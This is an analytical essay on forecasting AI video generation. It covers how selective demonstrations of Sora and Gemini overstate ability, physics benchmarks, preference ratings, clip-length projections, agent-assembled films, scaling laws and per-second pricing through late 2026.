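OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) presented clips up to a minute long. According to fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), they were significantly longer and more coherent than any competitor's. Sora could also animate a still picture, extend a video forwards or backwards in time, and gradually turn one video into another.

OpenAI mainly emphasized signs that Sora could simulate the world. People and objects kept their places in three-dimensional space as the camera moved, and often looked the same after leaving the frame and coming back. When a painter added strokes to a canvas or a man bit into a burger, the marks remained. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated both the game's world and the player's moves.

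OpenAI's launch page, *Sora*, also listed weaknesses, including that a person might bite a cookie and leave no mark. OpenAI had therefore listed lasting bite marks as an ability and missing ones as a failure. Both were accurate, because the model got bite marks right only some of the time. OpenAI also reported that Sora could not model shattering glass, confused left and right, lost track of camera paths and made objects appear from nowhere.

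Some faults were visible in the showcase itself. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* pointed out that in a clip of two pirate ships fighting in a cup, the rim of the cup rises out of the waves after the camera has moved past it. OpenAI chose that clip anyway, which suggests a flawless version was hard to get.

The most useful item for a forecaster was a set of clips that OpenAI made from the same prompt and starting noise after a base amount of training computation, 4 times that amount and 32 times that amount. Quality improved markedly from each clip to the next, and because the starting noise was the same, a lucky start could not explain the difference. But OpenAI chose which prompt to show, gave no score for quality and did not disclose the base amount. A forecaster could see that more computation had helped, but could not calculate how much the next increase would help.

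OpenAI did not disclose the model's design details or the source of its training data. It stated that Sora had generated every clip on the launch page without modification, which rules out editing but not repeated attempts. It did not say how many attempts the clips took, how long they took to generate or how much they cost.

Sam Altman provided better evidence of reliability that day when he asked people on X for prompts and posted some of the results within hours. OpenAI could not have prepared those clips in advance, although Altman chose which requests to answer and could have made several attempts at each.

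### The product ten months later

| | Preview, early 2024 | Product, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| Highest resolution | 1080p | 1080p |
| Time to make a clip | 10 to 20 minutes | Several minutes for 20 seconds at 1080p |
| Weaknesses OpenAI admitted | Complex physics, cause and effect, camera paths | Unrealistic physics, complex actions over long durations |

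PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024) gives the length and resolution of the product's videos. Windows Central's *It often generates unrealistic physics and struggles with complex actions* includes an OpenAI statement about the product's weaknesses. Filmmakers who tried the preview gave fxguide the earlier generation times.

Outsiders soon found the same faults. In *Sora*, Willison (2024) reported that his first prompt, for a pelican riding a bicycle, produced a bird that switched direction halfway through. He didn't mind much, because he thought OpenAI had designed the product for editing and remixing clips. Digital Trends' *Is this really the best Sora can do* described a test by the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee in which a subject's front and rear legs kept swapping places. It also described a clip of a gymnast whose limbs and head kept swapping places.

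OpenAI's February list of weaknesses was a better guide to the December product than the clips were. The difference between the clips and the product could have come from selection, from a weaker model, or from both. Romero (2024), in *OpenAI Christmas event*, suggested that Sora Turbo might be worse than the model OpenAI had shown.

OpenAI later described the preview more modestly. In 2024 it said Sora understood how things exist in the physical world. When it released Sora 2, it compared the original Sora with GPT-1, its first and very limited language model.

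### How much selection can hide

Suppose 5% of a model's clips are good and its developer generates 40 clips from one prompt. The chance that all 40 fail is 0.95^40, or 13%, so the developer has an 87% chance of getting at least one good clip to show.

| Share of clips that are good | Chance of a good clip in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 87% |
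| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A model that makes a good clip on 5% of attempts has an 87% chance of making at least one in 40 attempts, and a model that succeeds on 50% of attempts is almost certain to make one. A good clip picked from 40 attempts is therefore only weak evidence for the better model, with a likelihood ratio of 100/87, or about 1.15. A good clip on the first attempt would have a ratio of 50/5, or 10.

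Even a weak model can fill a page with good clips, because the developer can also drop prompts that don't work. If a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts gets 40 attempts at each of 25 prompts, it has about a 91% chance of producing a good clip for at least 20 of the prompts. The developer would throw away about 950 of the 1,000 clips. At $1.30 each, Forbes' later estimate for a Sora 2 clip, all 1,000 would cost $1,300.

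But picking the best clips cannot show something the model is unable to make. If a model succeeded once in 100,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts would have only about a 1% chance of producing a good clip. Demonstrations are therefore good evidence that an ability exists, and in February 2024 a coherent minute of generated video was newsworthy.

Once a product is available, customers can rerun the developer's published prompts. Twenty failures in a row would practically rule out a 50% success rate, but a model with a 5% success rate would have a 36% chance of failing all twenty attempts.

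### The work behind "Air Head"

One of the best-known films made with the Sora preview was "Air Head", a short by the Toronto company Shy Kids about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. The heise online article *Sora's "Air Head"* noted that OpenAI presented the film as made with Sora without mentioning any post-production. Viewers had questions because the film was longer than any clip Sora could make and had sound, which Sora could not generate.

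Patrick Cederberg, who handled the post-production, explained the work to fxguide. Three people made the film in a week and a half to two weeks. All of the footage came from Sora, but they changed a lot of it by hand:

- The balloon was sometimes the wrong colour or had a face on it, so they isolated it, recoloured it and painted out the faces.
- Many clips looked like slow motion although nobody had asked for it, so they adjusted the speed.
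- Sora would not pan up from the character's jeans to his head, so they generated a tall picture and moved a crop up it.
- They generated everything at 480p to save time, then enlarged it with other software.
- They graded the colours, added film grain, and supplied the music and the voice themselves.

Cederberg guessed that his team had generated 300 times as much footage as they used, but this doesn't match his mention of "hundreds" of clips of 10 to 20 seconds each. The film contains about 90 seconds of footage, so a ratio of 300 to 1 would mean 27,000 seconds, or 1,350 to 2,700 clips. If "hundreds" meant 500 clips of 15 seconds, the ratio was about 83 to 1.

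Neither figure is a take ratio, which is the number of clips generated for each clip used. If the average shot lasted four seconds, the film had about 22 shots, and the take ratio was somewhere between 20 and 120. Even this range overstates how often Sora failed. Shy Kids worked as documentary makers do, collecting far more material than they needed and working out the story while editing, so many of the unused clips may have been good.

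Cederberg estimated that Sora obeyed a request for a camera pan about six times in ten, which is a more direct measure of control. Such rates multiply when a shot has several requirements, so if Sora independently meets each of four requirements 60% of the time, only 13% of clips will meet them all.

### Demonstrations of images and conversation

Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video of December 2023 misled viewers by making Gemini appear to watch a person drawing, playing games and making gestures, and to reply aloud immediately. Google had actually given the model still frames and written prompts. In one scene, Gemini seemed to recognize rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, but the prompt Google later published contained pictures of all three gestures and a hint that they were part of a game.

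Gemini could interpret the pictures, so the ability in the video was partly real. But the video misled viewers about how fast and easy the conversation was, and a note about reduced delays and shortened answers did not make this clear. Google brought live conversation about a phone's camera view to the Gemini app in spring 2025, more than a year after the video. A forecaster who took the video literally would have been right to expect this kind of feature but would have expected it too early.

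OpenAI's sample images from GPT-4o, shown in May 2024, were a much better guide to what customers could later make. They included several lines of legible handwriting, which image generators of the time usually garbled. When OpenAI released the feature ten months later, customers could make such images themselves. OpenAI also labelled samples at the release with the number of attempts, such as "best of 8". That label is much more informative than no number, but it still leaves a wide range of possible success rates. For example, a model that succeeds 25% of the time has a 90% chance of producing at least one good image in eight.

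A viewer can inspect a finished image for mistakes, but an edited recording of a conversation, or of someone exploring an interactive world, leaves out the delays and failed attempts that a customer would experience. Demonstrations of interaction therefore deserve more suspicion than images do, unless the developer shows them live or without cuts.

### Whether more computation teaches a model physics

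OpenAI also argued that abilities such as keeping track of hidden objects had emerged in Sora from scale alone, without built-in rules about objects or three-dimensional space. It therefore considered continued scaling a promising path to simulators of the physical world. If OpenAI is right, a forecaster can expect errors in how generated videos depict physics to disappear as developers spend more on training.

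*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arguments on each side of its title question. Those who think the models can learn physics say that reliably predicting the next frame of a video requires knowing how things fall, flow and collide, and that language models learned grammar by a similar kind of prediction. Sceptics reply that a model that learns only from recorded video cannot test what causes what, and can make realistic video by reproducing common patterns.

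Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this by training video models from scratch on up to 3 million clips of balls rolling, colliding or falling in a simple simulated world. Each model received the first three frames of a new clip and generated the rest. The researchers knew the balls' true speeds from the simulation, so they could measure the error in the generated ones.

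For a ball rolling at a steady speed, the model with 310 million parameters had an error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the range of the training clips. That was close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. Outside that range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes reversed a slow ball mid-clip. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball.

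The results were more hopeful for new combinations of familiar objects. The researchers used eight types of object, four to a scene, which allows 70 combinations. When they trained a model on 6 combinations, people judged 67% of its clips of unseen combinations physically implausible. With 60 combinations, the figure fell to 10%. The researchers credited the greater variety, but the number of training clips also rose tenfold, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

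These results come from small models and videos of flat shapes. Commercial models train on a much wider range of footage, so fewer of their customers' requests fall outside it. Still, the results suggest that scaling should fix faults in common scenes and new combinations of familiar things sooner than faults in scenes unlike anything in the training data.

### Tests against real experiments

To build a test called Physics-IQ, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles and ran each one twice. A model receives either a single frame or up to the first three seconds, and generates the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things move, and how closely the pixels match. A score of 100 means the generated clip is as close to the real one as a second take of the same experiment is.

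| Model | Date of study or run | Score from one image | Score from a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | January 2025 | 10.0 | Not tested |
| Runway Gen 3 | January 2025 | 22.8 | Not tested |
| VideoPoet (Google) | January 2025 | 20.3 | 29.5 |
| Sora 2 | October 2025 | 42.8 | Not tested |
| Sora 2 | April 2026 | 12.7 | Not tested |
| Cosmos 3 Super (Nvidia) | June 2026 | 43.8 | 59.7 |

The original Sora had the lowest physics score of the models tested in January 2025, but its clips looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick out the generated clip from a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing, and 74.8% for Runway. Sora scored low on physics partly because it often cut to a new camera angle, which the test penalizes heavily. The researchers found no significant link between realism and physics, but with only eight model versions they could have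 detected only a strong one. Still, their results show that a forecaster cannot infer good physics from a realistic look.

Scores have roughly doubled since then. *Cosmos 3* (2026) also reported that scores rose when software generated several clips and kept the most promising one, from 43.8 to 48.9 for clips generated from an image and from 59.7 to 63.4 for clips generated from a video. This is also a form of selection, but a customer could use it too, though they would have to generate the extra clips.

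*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that the test had unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 videos and irrelevant movement in 59 of the recordings. Correcting these problems and the scoring considerably changed the ranking of six models. The best of them scored about 35 on the corrected test, so a large gap remained between generated and real video.

The most important finding for forecasters is that Sora 2's score on the original test fell from 42.8 in October 2025, just after its release, to 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from one run, but repeated runs in April varied by only about a point, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. Better prompts, which reduced unwanted camera movement, raised the April score to 25.3. OpenAI was rationing Sora during this period and may have switched to a cheaper version, though that is a guess.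 Whatever the cause, a test from launch week can overstate what customers get a few months later.

### Solving tasks without training for them

Supporters of scaling got their best evidence from Google's Veo 3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting video completed the task. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks judged by eye and 7 measured more systematically. The tasks included outlining objects, completing symmetrical patterns and moving a dot through a maze, none of which Google had trained Veo to do.

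Veo 3 solved 78% of the five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier. If all the mazes were equally hard, Veo 3's success rate per attempt would be only 14%, because 1 − 0.86^10 is 78%. The true average would be higher if some mazes were easy and others nearly impossible. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, also distinguished between any success, which suggests an ability, and a success rate near 100%, which is needed to show reliability.

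A language model rewrites prompts before Veo receives them, and it probably solved some of the puzzles, such as the Sudokus. It is less likely to have solved the mazes, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve them from the picture alone. Prompt wording also had a large effect, with a gap of 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts on one set of symmetry puzzles.

Later tests gave more evidence of the ability than of its reliability. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and found some potential, but also failures when objects were small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. In *Reasoning via Video* (2025), the fast version of Veo 3.1 scored 43.2 for fidelity on basic mazes, while the pro version scored 80.5 and Sora 2 scored 96.5. Because two versions of the same model can perform so differently, a forecaster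 needs to know which version a demonstration used.

By mid-2026, researchers had not shown that video models apply physical laws consistently. *Apple-π* (2026) found that models handled single laws better than events in which one law takes over from another, such as a fall followed by a collision, and simulated scenes better than real ones. The survey *World Models* (2026) concluded that the models capture regularities that usually match physical behaviour but do not enforce the laws, and that it is still unknown whether watching video is enough to learn them. Prompts make the question harder to settle. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) pointed out that an apple may fall in a clip because the model has learned about gravity or because the prompt said it would.

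OpenAI was right that scaling would improve video, but it has not yet shown that scaling produces a dependable simulator. An advertiser may not care, since a drink being poured only has to look right. Robot training is more demanding, because a plausible but wrong prediction can teach the robot the wrong movement. OpenAI listed complex physics as a weakness in February 2024, and Google still admitted trouble with it in November 2026, although video generation had improved rapidly in almost every other way.

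### Questions to ask about any demonstration

| Question | What to assume if the developer gives no answer |
|---|---|
| Could earlier systems do this in any number of attempts? | Yes; the demonstration shows better quality, not a new ability |
| How many attempts did each output take? | At least 40 |
| Who chose the prompts? | The developer, after seeing the results |
| What did people edit or add afterwards? | A great deal, if the result is a finished film |
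| Did the model respond live to the inputs on screen? | No |
| Will customers get the same version and settings? | No; they will get a faster, cheaper version with shorter outputs |
| How long did each output take, and what did it cost? | Too much for general release |
| Which faults did the developer admit, and which are visible? | Customers will see the visible ones, and probably others |
| Does a claimed trend come with scores and amounts of computation? | The direction may be right, but the speed is unknown |
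| Does it work on scenes unlike ordinary footage? | Much less often |

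## Measuring video quality and length and projecting them forward

A demonstration shows what one model could do on one date. To project quality forward, forecasters need a quantity that has been measured the same way several times. They have five such measures for video, each useful for a different kind of question.

| Measure | What a forecaster can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
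| Preference rating | Which model people prefer, and how often | Whether the preferred model is good enough |
| Automatic test | How models compare on fixed prompts, at low cost | Faults the software misses, and differences near the top score |
| Failure rate | Whether a model meets a written standard for one use | Readiness for other uses |
| Length of a single-generation clip | How long a shot one pass can cover | How long a joined video can be |
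| Training loss | How much more computation improves the model's predictions | Whether viewers notice |

### How preference ratings work

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes how it runs its blind comparisons in its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. About one comparison in five is a check with an agreed answer, and the company discards all the votes from a session that fails the checks. It then turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model:

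1. Each video model has a strength *s*. The chance that model A beats model B is *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B).
2. Software finds the strengths that best explain all the votes.
3. A model's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant.
4. If A leads B by *d* points, A is therefore 10^(*d*/400) times as strong, and its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a 100-point lead, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, so P = 1/1.562, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

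The constant in step 3 cancels out of every comparison, so the ranking's publisher can choose any value. Artificial Analysis now fixes Kling 3.0 Pro at 1,000. In June 2026 its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* fixed a ByteDance model at 1,000 instead, which put Kling 3.0 Pro at 1,093. A forecaster who combined the two tables would wrongly conclude that Kling 3.0 Pro had become 93 points worse.

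Ratings also can't show when quality is good enough. Suppose voters always prefer a usable clip to an unusable one, and otherwise choose at random. If a share *a* of model A's clips and a share *b* of model B's clips are usable, A wins ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2 of the comparisons. A 100-point rating lead then means that *a* is about 28 percentage points higher than *b*. That would be true if 98% of A's clips and 70% of B's were usable, or if 30% of A's and 2% of B's were, but an advertiser could rely on A only in the first case.

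The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (January 2026) reported that 11 of 36 generated videos had faults in motion or appearance, such as clothes that suddenly changed or limbs that melted and re-formed. That is a failure rate of 31%, above the 20% limit in the advertising example. With only 36 videos, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 47%.

### The leading models in November 2026

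Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led the text-to-video ranking on Arena, a public voting site, in the week of November 23 to 29, with a rating of 1540, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The order had not changed since the week before, when IT之家 gave these details:

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Votes | Chance that Omni 1.2 Flash beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
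| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | 1540 ± 16 | 1,714 | – |
| 2 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Google | 1513 ± 15 | 1,792 | 54% |
| 3 | Gemini Omni Flash | Google | 1509 ± 8 | 46,707 | 54% |
| 4 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 (Agent) | SpaceXAI | 1488 ± 19 | 1,249 | 57% |
| 5 | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1483 ± 8 | 72,137 | 58% |
| 7 | Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1476 ± 12 | 3,060 | 59% |
| 9 | FLUX 3 Video | Black Forest Labs | 1458 ± 9 | 30,913 | 62% |
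| 10 | Muse Video | Meta | 1457 ± 15 | 2,225 | 62% |

Early ratings can move by more than their margin of error. A week earlier, FLUX 3 Video had been fourth at 1491 ± 17, on 1,314 votes, according to IT之家. After almost 30,000 more votes, it had fallen 33 points, almost twice that margin. Omni 1.2 Flash's rating is based on similarly few votes, so it could also change.

Developers' own tests deserve even more caution. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available* reported the company's claim that FLUX 3 ranked first, ahead of Gemini Omni Flash and Seedance 2.0, but Arena's voters ranked it below both.

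Even independent rankings disagree, because they use different prompts, voters and settings. Sutter (2026), in *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026*, found a model with open weights, which anyone can download, in the top three on Artificial Analysis on November 13. It was probably MiniMax H3, which led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* table with a rating of 1159. The same model was eleventh on Arena. In October, seven models were within 19 points of each other on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which ranks models on animating a still picture, so voters would prefer the first to the seventh only about 53% of the time. A question about which company will have the best video model should therefore name the ranking, the category and the date.

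### Automatic tests and why they saturate

Votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers also use software to score videos. The best-known test, VBench, has 16 dimensions that cover picture quality, consistency over time, motion and agreement with the prompt. The standard version uses 946 prompts and five-second clips, and VBenchLong extends the test to 30 and 60 seconds, according to *Semantically Aligned KV Cache Compression for Efficient Agentic Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026). VBench's overall quality score combines measures of consistency, flicker, smoothness, aesthetics and image quality. Pretrained vision models and motion algorithms produce these measures, according to *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026).

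A test saturates when most models score near the maximum. *WorldJen* (2026), which proposes a competing test, tested six models on VBench and found that scores on three measures of steadiness over time had reached about 0.97 to 0.99. On most dimensions, the best and worst models were less than three percentage points apart.

The software calculates these scores by examining single frames or comparing neighbouring ones, so a model gets nearly full marks once its pictures stop flickering. A hand with six fingers in every frame would still count as consistent. VBench has a separate measure for human anatomy, but the six models' scores on it covered only 8% of the scale, compared with 30% on *WorldJen*'s nearest equivalent.

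A flat VBench score is therefore poor evidence that progress has stopped. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) reported that small gains on a version of VBench often corresponded to large improvements that human raters could see. Its developers had an interest in that conclusion because they were presenting their own improved model, but the *WorldJen* results also support it.

Newer automatic judges use AI models that process the whole clip. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) collected ten human judgements for each pair of clips in a test of visual reasoning. People's agreement with one another set a ceiling of 77% for the automatic judges. The paper's own scorer agreed with people slightly more than 60% of the time, GPT-5.5 54% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52%.

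*IsoVRBench* (2026) instead introduced one known flaw at a time and checked whether judges preferred the better clip. People beat the best of nine automatic judges on every type of flaw. The automatic judges did worst on flaws involving reused frames, which suggests they still have trouble detecting when a video has stopped moving properly.

### How long a single clip can be

Length seems easier to project than quality because it has a natural zero and nobody has to vote on it. But the record since 2022 does not form a smooth curve:

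| Date | System | Longest clip from one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Research systems | A few seconds |
| February 2024 | Sora, as demonstrated | 60 seconds |
| December 2024 | Sora, as sold | 20 seconds |
| April 2025 | Veo 2 | 8 seconds |
| August 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 10 seconds |
| August 2026 | Wan 3.0 | 30 seconds |
| November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 seconds |

The two Omni lengths come from Mediasat. The Wan 3.0 figure comes from a less reliable source, Build Fast with AI's *Best AI video models 2026*, but it matches Sutter's range of 15 to 30 seconds for leading models in November.

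A developer could probably sell longer clips than it does. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* explains that every added frame adds information the model must track, and that inconsistencies accumulate. The developer therefore sets the maximum length partly by deciding what cost and quality are acceptable.

To project when one pass could produce a 90-minute film:

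1. Ninety minutes is 5,400 seconds, which is 360 times as long as 15 seconds.
2. The number of doublings is log₂(360), or about 8.5.
3. At two doublings a year, that takes 4.2 years, until early 2031.

The weak point is the assumed rate. Three ways of measuring it give very different answers:

| Basis for the rate | Doublings a year | Starting length | Time to reach 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
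| Assumption above | 2 | 15 seconds | 4.2 years |
| Omni 1.1 to Omni 1.2 | 3.1 | 15 seconds | 2.8 years |
| Veo 2 to Omni 1.2 | 0.58 | 15 seconds | 15 years |
| Sora as sold to Wan 3.0 | About 0.35 | 30 seconds | More than 20 years |

The fastest rate is based on only 70 days and a single product update. The longer comparisons are more representative, and they suggest that two doublings a year is optimistic.

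A clip 360 times as long has 360 times as many tokens, so standard attention would also need about 130,000 times as much computation. Frame-by-frame generation, as in CausVid, avoids much of this computation. Tianwei Yin, who co-developed CausVid, told Scientific American in late 2025 that he expected systems to reach five minutes efficiently in 2026, and an hour not long afterwards by combining existing technologies. In November 2026, the leading commercial models were still generating clips of 15 to 30 seconds.

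### Why assembled video breaks the projection

Filmmakers have never needed a 90-minute shot. A feature film consists of hundreds or thousands of shots, most of them shorter than 15 seconds, so a system that can join clips doesn't have to wait for any of those 8.5 doublings. An AI agent can do the joining. Fan and colleagues divide the work into stages that largely follow those of a film crew:

1. The agent turns a brief into a script and a list of shots.
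2. It collects reference images so that characters, objects and places look the same throughout.
3. It generates one or more takes of each shot.
4. It inspects the takes, then rewrites a prompt, replaces a take or repairs part of one.
5. It edits the accepted takes together and adds whatever sound is missing.

The software around the agent, which the survey calls a harness, stores the project's state, gives the agent its tools and enforces a budget.

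In October 2026, vendors were advertising systems that join short clips into videos of up to ten minutes. The claimed length is easy to believe, since 40 clips of 15 seconds add up to ten minutes. The claims about quality need to be checked by independent viewers, because the story may not be coherent and a character's face may change between clips.

The limit on useful length then depends mainly on how well the agent checks its work. Suppose half of a model's clips are usable, and the agent accepts all of these but also one in ten of the bad ones. Of every 100 clips, it accepts 50 good and 5 bad, so one accepted clip in 11 is bad. A ten-minute video would contain three or four bad clips, and a 90-minute film about 33. If the agent accepted only one in 100 of the bad clips, the film would contain three or four.

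A forecaster interested in long videos should therefore follow the accuracy of automatic judges at least as closely as clip length. *VBVR-Pro* and *IsoVRBench* suggest that these judges still miss faults that people notice. Checking clips one at a time isn't enough either, because, as Fan and colleagues point out, a plausible clip can contradict the story, and repairing one part can break consistency elsewhere.

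Single clips are also becoming harder to distinguish from assembled videos. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Seedance 2.0 generates several shots, with cuts between them, in one pass. A question about length should specify whether cuts are allowed and whether software may join separate outputs.

### The feature-length films of 2026

By mid-2026, people had already assembled feature-length AI films. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) lists *Hell Grind*, at 95 minutes, and *Dreams of Violets*, at 75. A forecaster who relied on the single-clip projection would have expected the first 90-minute AI film in 2031, about five years too late.

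Both films took a lot of human work. According to FutureSearch, their makers generated thousands of clips by hand, chose among them and edited heavily. "Thousands" is too vague to give an exact take ratio, but it allows a rough comparison with "Air Head", the Sora short. If shots in *Hell Grind* last four seconds on average, the film has about 1,400 of them. Even 10,000 generations would then mean only about seven clips for each one used, compared with at least 20 for "Air Head". People also led the production of *Critterz*, an animated film that OpenAI supported.

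Reception was poor. FutureSearch's summary of the reviews lists "nonsensical" plots, jittery pictures, weak choreography, awkward dialogue and accents that changed. A better video model might fix the jitter and the accents. The plots and much of the dialogue are writing problems, which could persist even if every clip were flawless.

It was therefore possible in 2026 to make an AI film of at least 90 minutes, but an agent could not make one from a single prompt that audiences liked. Which of these a forecast is about matters much more than any uncertainty about clip length.

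### What scaling laws predict

Developers have a more precise way to project progress during training. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how a larger run will turn out. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *AC*^(−α)

where *C* is the amount of training computation, *L* is the loss and *L*₀ is the part of the loss that more computation cannot remove. Researchers fit *A* and α to their data. For a diffusion model, the loss is the average error when the model tries to recover clean video from noise, measured on clips kept out of training.

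If α were 0.1, ten times as much computation would cut the removable part of the loss by 21%, and halving that part would take about 1,000 times as much computation. Steady improvement can therefore require very fast growth in spending.

*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) confirmed that video generators follow scaling laws. Its formulas predict the loss from the model's size and the computing budget, and give the best batch size and learning rate, two training settings that engineers would otherwise find by trial and error. This helps a developer decide how large a model to train before paying for the full run.

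The researchers left out external tests of video quality because they found several hard to reconcile. Their laws therefore predict loss, not audience approval, and the two can differ a lot. Loss is an average over the whole clip, so a hand passing through a cup for half a second hardly changes it, even though that fault can make the clip useless to an advertiser. Outsiders also have trouble applying the laws because developers rarely publish how much computation they used.

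*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that later studies have also fitted scaling laws to automatic measures of generated output. Those measures are closer than loss to what viewers see, but a law fitted to a measure that saturates will predict a plateau even if viewers continue to notice improvements. The paper also tests whether larger models get better at keeping track of facts that are not visible on screen, which the experiments with simulated balls showed is a separate question from loss.

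### Fitting different curves to the same ratings

Forecasters have no scaling law for approval, so they often draw a curve through past ratings. Arena's text-to-video ranking provides almost a year of figures. These come from LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025), Arena (2026) in March and again in May, IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) in October, and the November rankings above.

| Date | Highest rating | OpenAI's highest-rated model |
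|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | 1383 | 1356 |
| March 6, 2026 | 1381 | 1367 |
| May 12, 2026 | 1457 | 1368 |
| October 12–18, 2026 | 1516 | – |
| November 23–29, 2026 | 1540 | 1367 (November 9–15) |

The rating of OpenAI's best model, in the right-hand column, changed by only one point between March and November, so the rise in the highest rating reflects better competitors rather than a general upward drift in ratings.

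Let *t* be the number of years since December 12, 2025. Three kinds of curve fit the data tolerably well:

- The straight line is *R* = 1369 + 177*t*.
- The exponential is *R* = 1367 + 26e^(2.03*t*), so the lead over OpenAI's model grows almost eightfold each year.
- The S-shaped curve is *R* = 1367 + *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))), which speeds up, slows down and levels off at 1367 + *K*.

The data don't determine where the S-shaped curve levels off, so the table shows two versions. With a ceiling of 1550, *r* is 6 and *m* is 0.46. With a ceiling of 1650, *r* is 3.2 and *m* is 0.8. The typical miss is the root-mean-square distance between a curve and the five ratings.

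| Curve | Typical miss | Highest rating forecast for December 31, 2027 | Chance that model would beat Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 16 points | 1731 | 75% |
| Exponential | 19 points | About 3000 | Over 99.9% |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 1550 | 14 points | 1550 | 51% |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 1650 | 17 points | 1645 | 65% |

The curves fit the past ratings about equally well, but their forecasts for 13 months later range from almost no progress to a model that practically never loses. The S-shaped curve with the lower ceiling fits best, but this is weak evidence for it because an S-shaped curve has an extra number to adjust and there are only five ratings. The ratings also jump when a developer releases a model. They were flat from December to March, then rose 76 points by May, so a forecaster who fitted a line in March would have predicted no progress.

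The exponential is the least credible of these curves because its forecast depends on arbitrarily treating OpenAI's rating as zero, when ratings have no natural zero. An exponential fitted to the ratings themselves gives 1757, close to the straight line's forecast. The straight line already assumes rapid improvement, since a gain of 177 points a year multiplies the leader's odds of beating any fixed model by about 2.8 each year.

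Ratings should level off somewhat if the prompts stay equally hard, because even a perfect model's lead would be limited. Under the simple voting rule used earlier, if 30% of the clips from OpenAI's model are usable, a perfect competitor would win 85% of comparisons. That is a lead of about 300 points, or a rating near 1670. But people tend to ask for harder things as models improve, which would raise this limit.

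A range of 1550 to 1730 is therefore a reasonable starting point for the end of 2027, with a little probability above and below it. Converting that range into a date for technical maturity would also require measuring the failure rate repeatedly on a fixed set of prompts. Two years of these measurements for one advertising task would be more useful than a much longer series of ratings.

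## Forecasting price, demand and legal obstacles

A video model can be good enough for advertising and still be commercially immature. Quality, price, repeat sales and legal access each need their own forecast, because quality can improve while any of the others gets worse.

### Price per second since 2024

The table shows what developers paid per second at 720p. Consumer subscriptions are harder to compare because they include other products and limit the number of clips.

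| Date | Model | Price per second | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Nova Reel (Amazon) | $0.08 | No |
| April 2025 | Veo 2 (Google) | $0.35 | No |
| July 2025 | Veo 3 (Google) | $0.75 | Yes |
| September 2025 | Veo 3, after a price cut | $0.40 | Yes |
| October 2025 | Sora 2 (OpenAI) | $0.10 | Yes |
| June 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | $0.10 | Yes |
| November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | $0.07 | Yes |
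| By November 2026 | FLUX 3 Video (Black Forest Labs) | $0.17 | Yes |

Google's price list gives the Veo 2 price and the lower Veo 3 price. Build Fast with AI dates the first Omni price to June 30, and eesel AI's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* shows the next version still cost about $0.10. According to The Decoder, FLUX 3 costs $0.29 a second in Full HD. Unofficial price lists can be badly out of date. The Rogue Marketing still listed Veo 3 at about $0.75 in May 2026, eight months after Google cut the price to $0.40.

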